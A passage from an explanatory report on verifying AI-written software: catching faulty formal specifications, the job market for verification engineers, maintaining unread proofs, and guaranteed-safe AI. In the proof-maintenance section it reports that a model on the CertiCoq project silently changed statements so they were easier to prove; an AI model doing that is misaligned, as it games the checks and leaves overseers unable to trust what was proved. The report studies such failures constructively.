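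Running the translation through Lean doesn't help. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so the textbook's n doesn't exist. But Lean's library function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The obvious translation therefore makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean proves the last line.

The theorem has little direct bearing on software. It rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but sets no limit on how often a model can be right about the specifications people actually need. Human experts can't settle every such case either. A translator can also avoid the decision by stating that n must exist and leaving someone to prove it. Dafny already requires a proof like this when a program picks a value with a certain property. Stating the assumption arguably adds to the original text, but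 an engineer would usually rather see a hidden assumption than have the model refuse the job.

The example does show that default values are a practical danger. The zero "inverse" in the matrix theorem caused the same kind of error in an ordinary textbook exercise. Lean's library has many such defaults because its functions must return something for every input. A reviewer who doesn't know them could check that a definition matches the English word for word and still miss the mistake.

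## How can a wrong specification be caught, and who can catch it?

A team can test a specification much as it would test a program, and a computer can run most of the tests. Some faults, though, are visible only to a person who knows what the software is for, or who knows what formal definitions tend to leave out. The checks below are roughly in the order a team would apply them, starting with the cheapest. This faulty specification of `Largest` serves as the example:

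```dafny
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
```

The condition `m in a` is missing, so the result doesn't have to occur in the list. The correct program from the first section still verifies, and Dafny reports no problem.

### Checking what was proved

The command `#print axioms` catches unproved gaps, and comparator catches any departure from the user's trusted file. Both are Lean tools described in the second section, and both run unattended.

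Listing the axioms is not enough by itself. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates this with small deceptive Lean files, most of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The axiom list exposes some of them, and rechecking the finished proof exposes one that had skipped the kernel. Others pass every automatic check because the proof is valid and only a definition is misleading. For example, if a file defines a prime as a number divisible only by 1 and itself, then 1 is prime.

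Comparator catches a changed definition only if the trusted file contains the right one, so a person still has to read that file. Xena gives an example from OpenAI's release of mathematics papers. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The Lean file that OpenAI prepared for comparator states only Corollary 5.4, so comparator can confirm only that corollary. Similarly, *formal-mathfin*, a Lean library of mathematical finance, has no `sorry`, but its own records list 19 of its 804 results as proving less than the theorem they are named after.

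Comparator also doesn't check whether the Lean proof follows the written one. Bastounis and colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't correspond to the written proof. This mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to rely on the written argument, but much less for software, where users rely on the theorem and seldom read the proof.

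These checks usually take few resources, but someone has to be able to rebuild the proof. Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes the Xena blog to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician's own machine ran out of memory, and the build succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The faulty `Largest` passes. Its proof assumes nothing, and it proves exactly the statement in the file.

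### Showing that the assumptions can be met

The simplest way to rule out an impossible precondition is to find an input that meets it. For `Largest`, the list 2, 5, 3 works. If nobody can find one, the team can ask the verifier to prove `false` from the precondition alone. With the precondition `|a| < 0`, Dafny succeeds immediately, which proves that no input is allowed. If the attempt fails, the result is inconclusive, because the solver may have missed the contradiction.

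To produce test cases for VeriContest, Xie and colleagues automated the search for inputs that meet a problem's precondition. A language model wrote an input generator for each problem, and Verus had to prove that every input from the generator meets the precondition. Each generated input also shows that the precondition can be met.

One example isn't enough, however. The list `[7]` meets the precondition `|a| == 1`, which excludes nearly every list anyone would use. The team should try a range of realistic inputs, and someone who knows the application is best placed to list them. This takes minutes for one function, but for an operating system an engineer has to prove that the state after booting meets every invariant, and that proof can be substantial.

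The faulty `Largest` passes this check as well, since its precondition is right.

### Running the postcondition on right and wrong answers

Post2Exe, the tool that Xie and colleagues built, turns a Verus postcondition into an ordinary Rust program. Given an input and an output, the program answers whether the postcondition accepts the pair. Applied by hand to the faulty `Largest` and the list 2, 5, 3, the same test gives:

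| Output | Right verdict | Verdict of the faulty specification |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | Reject | Reject |
| 3 | Reject | Reject |
| 6 | Reject | Accept |

The last row shows the fault. A tester who tried only numbers from the list would have missed it, so the choice of wrong outputs matters a lot.

Xie and colleagues produced wrong outputs in three ways. A language model wrote five subtly broken versions of each program, another tool made small mechanical changes such as swapping operators, and a script altered the right answers directly, for example by adding 1 to a number or reversing a list. A broken version of `Largest` would often return another element of the list, which the faulty specification rejects. Adding 1 to the right answer, 5, gives 6. The median problem in VeriContest has 2,610 wrong outputs and about 270 right ones.

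Skimming the specification is a poor substitute for this test, because names can mislead. In an example by Vempaty and colleagues, a condition called `MaxCorrect` accepts 0 as the largest element of 5, 3, 7.

Post2Exe converted 854 of VeriContest's 1,006 postconditions. It can't handle some statements, such as those about all whole numbers, because a program can't try every number. Harder problems need such statements more often. On LeetCode, Post2Exe failed on 5.3% of the easy problems and 18.0% of the hard ones.

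A prover can help check a specification that can't be run as a program. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes COINS, a method that inserts trusted test values into a Rocq specification and then tries to prove the resulting statement. A successful proof is reliable evidence, but a failed one is ambiguous because the statement may be true and too hard for the prover.

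Both methods need a reliable source of right answers. Programming contests have accepted solutions, but for new software a person who knows the application has to decide what the answers should be.

### Changing the program

The team can also break the program on purpose and run the verifier again. Suppose someone adds the line `m := m + 1;` after the loop in `Largest`, so that the program returns 6 for the list 2, 5, 3. The broken program still verifies against the faulty specification. If the team restores `m in a` to the specification, Dafny rejects the file.

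If a proof still holds after a change to the code, the specification probably doesn't cover whatever the change affected. But the change may also be harmless. For example, replacing `>` with `>=` in the comparison inside the loop never changes the result. A broken proof is less informative, because the old loop invariants may no longer fit the new code.

This method is most useful when the team already knows which mistakes it fears. Stanford's VeriBench includes 227 pairs of safe and unsafe programs. In one pair, a function copies bytes into a buffer, and only the safe version first checks that they fit. A theorem that only describes the copied bytes doesn't distinguish the two versions. To distinguish them, the theorem has to include the condition that copying succeeds only if the source is no longer than the destination. DeepMind's researchers used the same idea when they put old bugs back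 into their test version of Signal.

Each change requires running the verifier once, which takes little compute for a small Dafny file but a lot for a proof with hundreds of thousands of lines.

### Proving that only one answer is possible

For a function with a single right answer, the team can ask the verifier to prove that the specification allows only one:

```dafny
lemma OnlyOneAnswer(a: seq<int>, m: int, n: int)
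  requires |a| > 0
  requires forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
  requires forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= n
  ensures m == n
{
}
```

Dafny can't prove this, because for the list 2, 5, 3 both 5 and 6 meet the conditions. If the lemma also requires `m in a` and `n in a`, it becomes the lemma from Dafny's test suite in the second section, and Dafny can prove it. Unlike the test with wrong outputs, this check doesn't require anyone to think of the number 6.

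A specification can allow only one answer and still be wrong. If a program should return the largest element, but someone reversed the comparison in both the program and the specification, both would describe the smallest element and every proof would still succeed. However, the verifier has proved that, for every permitted input, the program's answer is the only one that meets the specification. If the specification is wrong about one of those inputs, the program is too, so an ordinary test of the program can reveal the fault.

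The check doesn't suit every task. Serbanuta and colleagues note that VeriContest has 61 extra problems whose outputs need a specially written judge. This is presumably because more than one answer can be right. For a route planner, the engineer might instead prove that any two permitted routes have the same length.

### Comparing the model with the real program

The checks so far assume that the formal model matches the real program. The team can test this by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results.

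The sorting routine mentioned two sections ago compares 32-bit numbers by subtracting them, but its model uses integers of unlimited size. The subtraction overflows for a quarter of random 32-bit pairs, and the routine then puts them in the wrong order. A test of 24 random pairs would miss this error only about once in a thousand tries. But tests that used only numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 would never find it.

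Purely random inputs rarely contain duplicates, because two random 32-bit numbers are almost never equal. The input generators for VeriContest therefore have special modes that produce many duplicates, the largest permitted sizes, and values at the edge of the permitted range.

In the liblzma project, this kind of comparison led to six corrections before the main proofs began. The runs need no supervision, but an engineer must first establish which part of the model corresponds to which part of the running program. Someone must also trigger rare events, such as power failures and duplicated network packets, that don't occur in ordinary runs.

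### Writing the specification twice

A second team or model can write a specification from the same requirements without seeing the first. A prover then tries to show that the two allow the same outputs. The second version of `Largest` might require `m` to be the last element of the sorted list. For 2, 5, 3 it allows only 5, while the faulty version also allows 6, so the proof fails and the difference points to the fault.

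Proving a specification equivalent to a trusted one is easiest when the trusted one already exists, as it did for the CompCert port. Otherwise the team has to write a second specification and complete a proof that may be difficult. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5.5 try to prove that model-written preconditions were equivalent to the reference ones. They tested the postconditions instead, because they judged that the models of the time couldn't reliably prove equivalence for those.

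Two versions can also agree because they share the same error. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes a similar practice in mathematical research. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find errors in it, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent. Suppose two models each misread a requirement 10% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would misread it 1% of the time. If the same ambiguous sentence misleads both, the figure could be as high as 10%.

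The second author probably shouldn't see the code either. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on 1,403 C programs. The models wrote a formal specification from an English requirement and code that might not meet it. These specifications were worse at revealing whether the code met its requirement than HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons about the program in ordinary language. When the code was correct, adding the requirement didn't increase the share of specifications that passed verification. One possible explanation is that the models mostly described what the code did, in which case their specifications would treat bugs as intended behavior.

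### Asking the user

A model can also translate the specification back into plain language for the person who asked for the software. The faulty `Largest` would become something like "Given a list with at least one number, the result is at least as large as every number in the list." Many readers would think this describes the largest element. The translation might also hide the fault if the model infers the intended meaning and writes "returns the largest element".

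A concrete question, such as "For the list 2, 5, 3, would 6 be an acceptable answer?", is much harder to misread, and anyone who knows what the function is for can answer it. The team can get such questions automatically from the other checks, for example when the specification allows two outputs for the same input or when two specifications disagree on a case. There seems to be no published measurement of how many faults users find this way.

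Better displays may help people who can read Lean catch wrong specifications. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* website places statements from research papers beside their Lean versions and links to the definitions. A notice on the site warns that people still need to verify that the Lean versions match the originals.

### How well models and people find faults

A model judge costs little and finds some faults. Breen and colleagues had one review the 250 specifications in their contest benchmark, and people then reviewed by hand the 14 (5.6%) it flagged. Nobody appears to have reviewed the other 236 by hand. More thorough checks on VeriContest led to corrections in 13.1% of its specifications. The benchmarks differ, so faults the judge missed may not explain the whole gap, but other evidence also suggests that judges miss many faults. In a test by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex approved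 about a quarter of its own faulty specifications.

Stanford compared a model's scores with those of human raters who used the same guidelines. The correlation was about 0.61, so the model's scores accounted for a little over a third of the variation in the human scores. The model's scores are good enough for deciding what to review first, but not for final approval.

Experts miss many faults too. Xie and colleagues report how they found each of the 132 specifications they had to correct:

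| Check | Specifications corrected |
|---|---|
| Expert review before the tests | 45 |
| Post2Exe | 60 |
| Expert review of postconditions that Post2Exe couldn't run | 13 |
| Expert review of preconditions | 14 |

At least two experts had independently reviewed each problem before the tests began, so the reviewers had probably missed the 60 faults that Post2Exe found.

The last two rows show how much a single reviewer can miss. The two reviewers initially disagreed about 23 of these 27 faulty specifications, so in each of those cases one reviewer had approved a faulty specification. One specification was for a problem about making burgers of two sizes with no tomato or cheese slices left over. The program should return the number of each size, or an empty list if this is impossible. The specification required a solution to exist whenever the program returned two numbers, but it didn't require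 the program to return two numbers whenever a solution existed, so a program that always returned an empty list would have met it.

These numbers also give a rough estimate of how many faults both reviewers missed. They disagreed about 10 of the 13 faulty postconditions, and presumably both rejected the other 3. Suppose they worked independently and each noticed a fault with probability p. The ratio of faults noticed by both to faults noticed by only one would then be p² to 2p(1 − p). Setting this equal to 3 to 10 gives p = 0.375, which implies about 21 faults in total, of which both reviewers missed about 8. The estimate is shaky, because the numbers are small and these were unusually complicated postconditions that had already passed one review. Still, it suggests that two experts catch many more faults than one but can still miss some.

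Review took about seven minutes per contest problem, and the specifications averaged 32 lines. At that pace, reading the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs once would take about 95 hours. The actual review would probably take longer, because those definitions depend on one another, unlike the contest problems.

Very little evidence exists on whether ordinary programmers can catch a wrong specification. In the closest study, reported in *SpecSyn* (2026), programmers rated specifications from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for how well they explained a program. The ratings for the two best tools did not differ significantly from those for the reference specifications. This measures how convincing a specification looks, but not whether a programmer would notice a fault in it. A better study would give faulty specifications to programmers untrained in formal methods and count how many faults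 they found, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Supervising a proof in an unfamiliar field

Sometimes the person supervising the agent can't judge the statement at all. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes such a case. Traytel develops tools that let AI agents work with Isabelle, but calls himself "quite clueless" about financial mathematics. For a summer project, he had Claude formalise the main theorem of a new paper on relative arbitrage, a mathematical account of beating the market. The proof was meant as a surprise for his second cousin, who co-wrote the paper. He wanted a subject he felt detached from so that he wouldn't be tempted to check on the agent every hour.

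Claude worked almost non-stop for three weeks and completed a proof of more than 100,000 lines. Claude Fable 5 drafted as much as the subscription's limits allowed, and Claude Opus 5 then continued from its notes and plans. Traytel's main instruction was little more than a request to formalise the paper in Isabelle. After that, he mostly encouraged the agent to keep going and occasionally suggested that it check the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle proofs, before formalising a new concept.

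That suggestion is the part of his supervision most relevant to the specification. Other people have usually read and used a definition from the Archive, whereas a new definition needs its own review. Traytel could give this advice without knowing any finance, and he could confirm that Isabelle accepted the result. But the main theorem's statement is rather complex, and he writes that he is in no position to discuss the mathematics. His cousin knows what the theorem should be, but would have to read it in Isabelle or trust someone's translation, so a proper review would probably need both of them.

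The project is good evidence that an agent can complete a long proof when its supervisor doesn't know the subject, but it isn't evidence that such a supervisor would notice a wrong definition.

### Who has to do what

Computers can do a large part of each check, but almost all of them need a person at some point:

| Check | What can run unattended | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms and comparator | The whole comparison | Approving the trusted statement (engineer and application expert) |
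| Assumptions can be met | Searching for an example | Listing the inputs that must be allowed (application expert) |
| Right and wrong outputs | Generating and running them | Settling the right answers (application expert) |
| Changed program | Making changes and rerunning the proof | Interpreting the proofs that survive (engineer) |
| Only one answer | Attempting the proof | Deciding whether several answers are acceptable (application expert) |
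| Model against program | Running both | Connecting the model to the real system (engineer) |
| Second specification | Writing and comparing it | Resolving disagreements (application expert) |
| Questions in plain language | Generating the questions | Answering them (application expert) |

For a self-contained function like `Largest`, an application expert with good tools could probably do nearly all of the human work without reading any logic. The team could rerun the automatic parts after every change, like ordinary tests.

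Application experts could not check the specification of a system like xv6 on their own. At one stage, its theorem about crashes assumed that every reboot began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An application expert could have said at once that this was wrong, but only if someone had first found the assumption among thousands of lines of definitions and realised that it mattered. Finding it, and knowing which other assumptions to look for, is work for a verification engineer.

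## If proofs become cheap, are fewer verification engineers needed?

Specialists will probably spend much less time on each project, but the total need for them could still grow, because cheaper verification may lead companies to verify far more software. There seem to be no statistics on either effect, so most published forecasts are based on an opinion about which work will remain once models write the proofs.

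### What work will remain

Kleppmann thinks that models could write proofs without expert guidance within a few years. The hard part will then be the specification. Reading or writing one will still take expertise, but he considers this vastly quicker than writing a proof by hand. He says programmers wouldn't need to read AI-written code that came with a proof, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces. He suspects that culture, not technology, will soon hold verification back. His post gives no sign of a commercial interest.

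De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, expects writing specifications to become the core of ordinary engineering. He suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For `Largest`, that could be a program that sorts the list and takes the last element. A model then writes a fast version and proves that the two always agree. Most programmers could write the slow version without learning any logic, so this would move work away from verification engineers. The method wouldn't help with a goal such as "no attacker can read the message", which has no simple program to compare against.

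De Moura means engineers in general when he writes that the engineer's role "does not shrink". He also says that the value of verification doesn't lie in the verification workforce, so his forecast could hold even if there were few specialists. He created Lean, which his article promotes, so he has a stake in the outcome. Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, introduces him as a vice president at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and the chief architect of the organisation that develops Lean.

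Galois agrees that AI is making proofs abundant, but thinks the limit is now that proofs from different projects don't fit together. Suppose one team verifies a compression library using one mathematical model of C's memory, and another team uses a different model to verify a program that calls the library. The two proofs can't be combined into a proof about the whole program until someone relates the two models. Galois wants a single extensible semantics for each major language, verified compilers, and foundations that all the tools share. Building these would take a lot of specialist labour at first, but later projects could reuse the results. Galois works on such projects, so it would benefit if others took its advice. It is also inconsistent about how easy proofs have become, since its *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* still calls them extraordinarily difficult, even for experts.

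Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer Runtime Verification sells verification and audits, think the bottleneck is now specifying, modelling and choosing abstractions. Their example is a queue that several threads use at once. Someone has to decide whether to prove that it never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that one stalled thread can't block all the others. Someone also has to decide whether the program can run out of memory and which operations count as indivisible. Each choice leads to a different theorem, and a faster prover doesn't help with these choices.

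Keles is more concerned about the people who judge the results, because he thinks the amount of "verified" software is growing much faster than their number. He wants people to state which properties hold and what the proof relies on, instead of calling software verified. He also expects verification to suit some software much better than the rest. A database is like a car's engine, with a clear interface and clear rules, while a user interface is like the seat, for which no formula exists. If he is right, demand for verification is limited, because much software will never have a complete specification to check it against.

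All five think proofs are becoming easier to produce. They disagree about whether programmers can do the remaining work or specialists are needed, and their answers tend to match what each has to sell. The two companies that sell expertise think the bottleneck is work that experts do, while Lean's creator writes that it is shifting to the verification platform. They may still be right, and the high error rates in model-written specifications support Tolmach and Klaus.

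### How much faster the whole job becomes

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 75 on the proof and 25 on everything else. If models make the proof 20 times faster, it takes 3.75 days and the project takes 28.75, so the whole project is about 3.5 times faster. Even if the proof took no time, the other 25 days would remain, so the project could be at most four times faster.

In general, if proof makes up a share p of the work and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by this factor:

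speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. It gives these results:

| Share of the work that is proof | Proof 5 times faster | Proof 20 times faster | Proof takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 97% | 4.5 | 12.7 | 33 |

Once proofs are 20 times faster, speeding them up further makes little difference unless proof was nearly all of the work. Proof's share of the work matters much more, and it is hard to determine.

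seL4 shows why. Its specifications took about 7 person-months, its proofs 11 person-years, and its proof tools and libraries 9 person-years. If only the 11 years count as proof, the share is 53%, and proofs that are 20 times faster would halve the total. If the tools count too, the share is 97% and the whole job becomes 13 times faster. But the team also corrected its specifications hundreds of times while it was proving things. If a quarter of the 20 years really went into understanding and correcting the design, the share falls to 73% and the speed-up to a little over 3. The same project therefore supports any answer from 2 to 13.

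If proof makes up 75% of the work, automating it can reduce expert labour per line by a factor of four at most, but the estimate for xv6 is at least fivefold. Either proof takes up more than 80% of such a project, or the agents also sped up other work. The second is quite plausible, since agents also helped with designs and reviews.

More direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, the report on repairing a verified garbage collector with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April 2026, but the engineer kept working until 3 May. Nearly a third of the prompts (134 of 415) came after 29 April, and many of them were for checking assumptions, tidying up the proof and merging it into the main project. Prompts are a crude measure of effort, but some of the earlier ones also concerned the specification, so probably more than a third of this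 engineer's work was on something other than the proof.

The calculation also assumes that the other 25 days of work stay the same. If models halved that time, the example project would become 6.2 times faster. If the team instead needed 10 extra days to review what the agents had produced, the project would become only 2.6 times faster.

### How much more verification people might buy

If the specialist labour needed per project falls by a factor of 3.5, total labour stays the same when companies verify 3.5 times as much software. It falls by 43% if they verify twice as much, and nearly triples if they verify ten times as much.

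There is enough unverified software for that. *&Truth launches Atlas map of open-source C verification* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a map by the start-up &Truth that covers more than 100 million lines of open-source C in over 3,000 codebases. At the xv6 rate of about 0.03 person-days per line, verifying all of it would take about 14,000 person-years. If 300 people in the world can direct such work, they would need 46 years. At the rate of SafeJIT, whose proof covers only crashes, they would need about six. Nobody is likely to pay for all of this, and both rates come from unusually capable people, so the figures show only that specialists won't run out of code to verify.

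Demand for verification depends on its value as well as its cost. In *Formal methods and the future of programming* (June 2026), the trading firm Jane Street explains why it is building a formal methods team after 25 years of considering them not worth the cost outside special cases like hardware. One reason is that models make the tools easier to use. The others concern the benefits. The firm's programmers spend a lot of time checking code written by agents, and proofs could take over some of that checking. Agents also work better when they get precise feedback.

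*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person with consumer AI subscriptions produced and verified a system in five weeks, from the application down to the chip design. It concludes that development at AI speed is usable only with machine verification. If so, demand for verification will grow with the amount of AI-written code. However, that person was a formal-methods specialist, and the paper doesn't claim that others could do the same.

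The audit firm Least Authority is more cautious. Its *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) finds that formal methods are spreading, but that a complete proof about deployed code rarely fits into an engagement of a few weeks. Clients often have no full specification, their code is still changing, and it passes through several unverified translation steps before it runs. Cheaper proofs wouldn't remove any of these obstacles. The firm instead uses Lean and an SMT solver to find suspicious cases, and experienced auditors trace each one back to the code to see whether it is a real defect or a flaw in the model. The firm sells those auditors' time, so it has a reason to stress their importance.

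Some of the new demand may not require specialists. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude to apply formal tools to a software kit for building agents. A few prompts led to 16 proposed fixes. This didn't prove the software correct, but a team that only wants to find bugs may not need a proof, because it can confirm each bug by running the program.

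Prices could also rise again. Alcides Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* (2026), agrees that models have made proof expertise less scarce, but points out that AI companies currently subsidise their use. He expects cheaper, less ambitious methods to become attractive again if the subsidies stop.

### Hiring and investment

Investors expect demand to grow. Three start-ups announced funding between June and November 2026, for a total of about $99 million:

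- Pramaana Labs raised $27 million to check AI answers against formal rules in fields such as tax and medicine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026).
- &Truth raised $70 million to check code against formal requirements, as Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports.
- Sequent raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*.

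This money is weak evidence about jobs, because these companies mean to automate much of what verification engineers do. For now, though, they are competing to hire the same people. &Truth's team includes Clark Barrett and Ilya Sergey, both established verification academics, and Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's main developers. Ullrich (2026) announced that he was joining while keeping his role at Lean, and that the company was hiring.

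A job posting at Index Ventures is for a role working with customers of Aristotle, Harmonic's proof agent. Applicants must have practical experience with at least one proof assistant, so even a company that sells automated proofs wants staff who understand them. The role requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, with a master's or doctorate preferred, which is less than the doctoral-level training Kleppmann considers necessary.

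The duties of Homebrew's *Formal Verification Engineer*, a chip-design role, include building and maintaining proofs and working with other teams to identify which properties are worth proving. Code Metal's *Research Engineer* (2026) offers a specialist in formal methods $180,000 to $266,800 a year. Jane Street's *Formal Methods Engineer* requires no experience with functional programming, although many proof assistants are built around it. Certora's *Senior Formal Verification Researcher (EST to GMT+4)* is a role at a company that checks programs that run on blockchains.

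These few postings don't show whether the number of jobs has risen, because there is no comparable set from before the models improved. They also leave out jobs that employers decided not to advertise because an agent could do the work. The best evidence of a continuing shortage is an opinion from Shull (2026), whose slides for a May 2026 conference list the limited availability of expertise in government and industry among the reasons formal methods have been hard to adopt.

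### Who maintains proofs that nobody has read?

A team can maintain a proof without reading it, as long as the team understands the theorem and has a model that can repair the proof. In the compression library lean-zip, agents repeatedly rewrite the program to make it faster. After each change, Lean checks the proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The change has to wait until that proof works, so no one had to inspect every change. Lorica reports that in one benchmark the library compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust.

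This works because the theorem stays the same. An early version of the theorem required the data to be smaller than one gigabyte. De Moura explains that this limit came from the way the agent built its proof and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. A maintainer who finds such a limit in a theorem years later can't tell whether the program fails on larger files or the limit only made the proof easier. Somebody would have to ask the agent to prove the theorem without the limit.

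The harder case is a change that makes an old assumption false, as in the CertiGC project. Its garbage collector sorts objects by age and usually cleans up only the young ones. The original proof assumed that old objects never point to younger ones. That was no longer true once programs could modify existing objects, and a collector that ignored pointers from old objects to younger ones could throw away an object still in use. The new collector keeps a list of these pointers, and the new invariant is that every such pointer is on the list.

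Codex proposed this invariant and wrote the first formal version of it, but the engineer had to understand the collector to decide that it was the right one. Two days after Rocq had accepted the main theorem, an audit found that the specification of the C code still assumed there were no such pointers. The proof of the C code therefore left out exactly the programs that the new collector was meant to support. People had written that assumption years before Codex was involved, and nothing about it would have made Rocq reject the proof. To find it, someone had to ask whether the two halves of the proof matched.

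Agents may also create such problems themselves. In the CertiCoq compiler project, Paraskevopoulou found that the model had silently changed some statements to make them easier to prove. The mistake was discovered because the top-level theorem no longer followed from the changed statements. A change to a statement that nothing else depends on would have gone unnoticed, so someone still has to read the statements, if not the proofs.

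Some of the difficulty of repairing proofs comes from poor tools, and better ones could remove it. Paraskevopoulou's agent could only edit files and read error messages, and it often got stuck on names that change whenever a proof changes. Codex could query Rocq directly for the current state of a proof, and did so about 2,100 times. The engineer thought this saved time but didn't measure it.

The choice of verifier also affects upkeep. De Moura argues that proofs found by SMT solvers often break when the solver is updated, or when someone rewrites a specification without changing its meaning. A Lean proof records every step for the kernel to check, so it doesn't depend on a solver's search succeeding again. He is promoting his own system, but the practitioners who complained that proofs break for no good reason describe a similar problem.

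Unread proofs make a team dependent on the models. If access becomes expensive or the provider withdraws it, the team still has a valid proof of the current version but may be unable to update it. People who have never read a 200,000-line proof could perhaps learn it well enough to update it, but with the 1.6 million lines of the xv6 proof, they might do better to start again. The specification is the part worth keeping readable, because a new model can use it to rebuild the rest, as one did for a cryptographic library in less than half a day.

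### Where the next experts will come from

The experts who directed the projects in this field developed their judgement by writing proofs themselves. If beginners leave proof writing to agents, it isn't clear how they will learn which invariants hold or where a specification tends to go wrong.

Beginners learn a lot from failed proofs because they have to find out what is wrong. When an agent does the work, it runs into these failures and the beginner sees only a finished file. Teams could preserve part of the lesson by requiring agents, as the liblzma project did, to stop and explain why a statement can't be proved. A junior engineer could then practise deciding whether the agent is right.

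Congdon argues that reviewing an AI-written specification is useless unless the reviewer knows the proof system well enough to find holes in the specification. He quotes Wayne's remark that every expert in the specification language TLA+ would probably fit in "a large schoolbus", and wants undergraduate computer science courses to include formal verification. In 2020, however, many universities were cutting such courses.

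Interest in the tools is growing. De Moura counted over 200,000 users of Lean's programming environment in February 2026, and slides from Lean (2026) list more than 250,000 installations by June, along with 9,000 public code repositories that depend on Lean. The June figure is the sum of counts from two download sites, so someone who uses two editors may be counted twice. Many of these people are mathematicians, and installing Lean takes far less skill than judging the specification of an operating system. Still, some of them will go on to learn the other skills that verification requires.

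Few programmers today can read machine code, and software hasn't suffered much, because a small number of compiler experts serve everyone else. On the optimistic view suggested by Kleppmann's comparison, verification could go the same way, and most people won't need the old skills. Like a compiler, proof checkers, common libraries and language models of the kind Galois wants to standardise can each serve many programs, so the comparison works well for them. It works less well for a company's payroll system or a new network protocol, because every new system needs its own specification, and someone has to decide afresh what correct behaviour is.

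Such a shortage would also take a long time to show, because the present experts can supervise agents for decades. Projects could go well for years while few people learn to replace them. The studies of students using AI tools measured how many exercises they completed, which is weak evidence of how well they would later spot a faulty specification. A university could test this by having one group of students write proofs by hand for a term while another directs agents, then giving both groups the same flawed specifications to review.

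## Does proof automation supply the people that guaranteed-safe AI research lacks?

Proof automation can replace only some of the people that guaranteed-safe AI research lacks. This research aims to prove limits on the harm an AI system can do, and language models can take over much of the proof work. The field also needs people who can describe the relevant part of the world in mathematics and people who can define harm, and proof automation does much less to replace them.

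### A guarantee in three parts

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

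The proof about `Largest` had the same parts on a tiny scale. Its world model was the precondition and Dafny's rules for running a program.

One example from guaranteed-safe AI research is a machine that makes DNA to order. An AI system screens the orders and should refuse any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or a poison. The world model relates the structure of molecules to disease, the specification sets the highest acceptable risk, and the verifier proves that the risk from a given sequence does not exceed that limit. Nobody has to understand how the AI system reaches its decisions, because the machine only acts on decisions that pass the verifier.

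The guarantee depends heavily on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and the system takes 1,000 steps, this guarantees a probability of only 37%. A guarantee of 99% would require an ε of about one in 100,000. Someone has to estimate ε from evidence about the world, because a better prover can't provide it.

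### Which specialists are missing

The three parts need rather different people:

| Part | General expertise | For the DNA machine |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Mathematics of uncertain systems, and the science of the field | Virologists, toxicologists, statisticians |
| Safety specification | Judgement about acceptable risk, and formal logic | Biosecurity experts, regulators, verification engineers |
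| Verifier | Formal proof and proof tools | Verification engineers |

The largest public effort described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its researchers come from a wide range of fields. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes theory teams with expertise in dynamical systems, probability, type theory, proof theory and category theory, the abstract study of how structures fit together. A 2025 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists six teams from economics, law, policy, social science and philosophy for questions about society's values and governance.

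When proponents say expertise is scarce, they mostly mean expertise in formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees about even simple properties of software require "highly specialised cognitive labour". Ammann, who directs the ARIA programme, writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that formal methods take a lot of time and specialised expertise. Tegmark and Omohundro, in *Provably safe systems* (2023), cite an estimate that only about one in a thousand AI researchers works on safety, but the estimate covers all safety research. No one seems to have counted how many people each of the three parts of guaranteed-safe AI lacks.

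### How ARIA changed its plans

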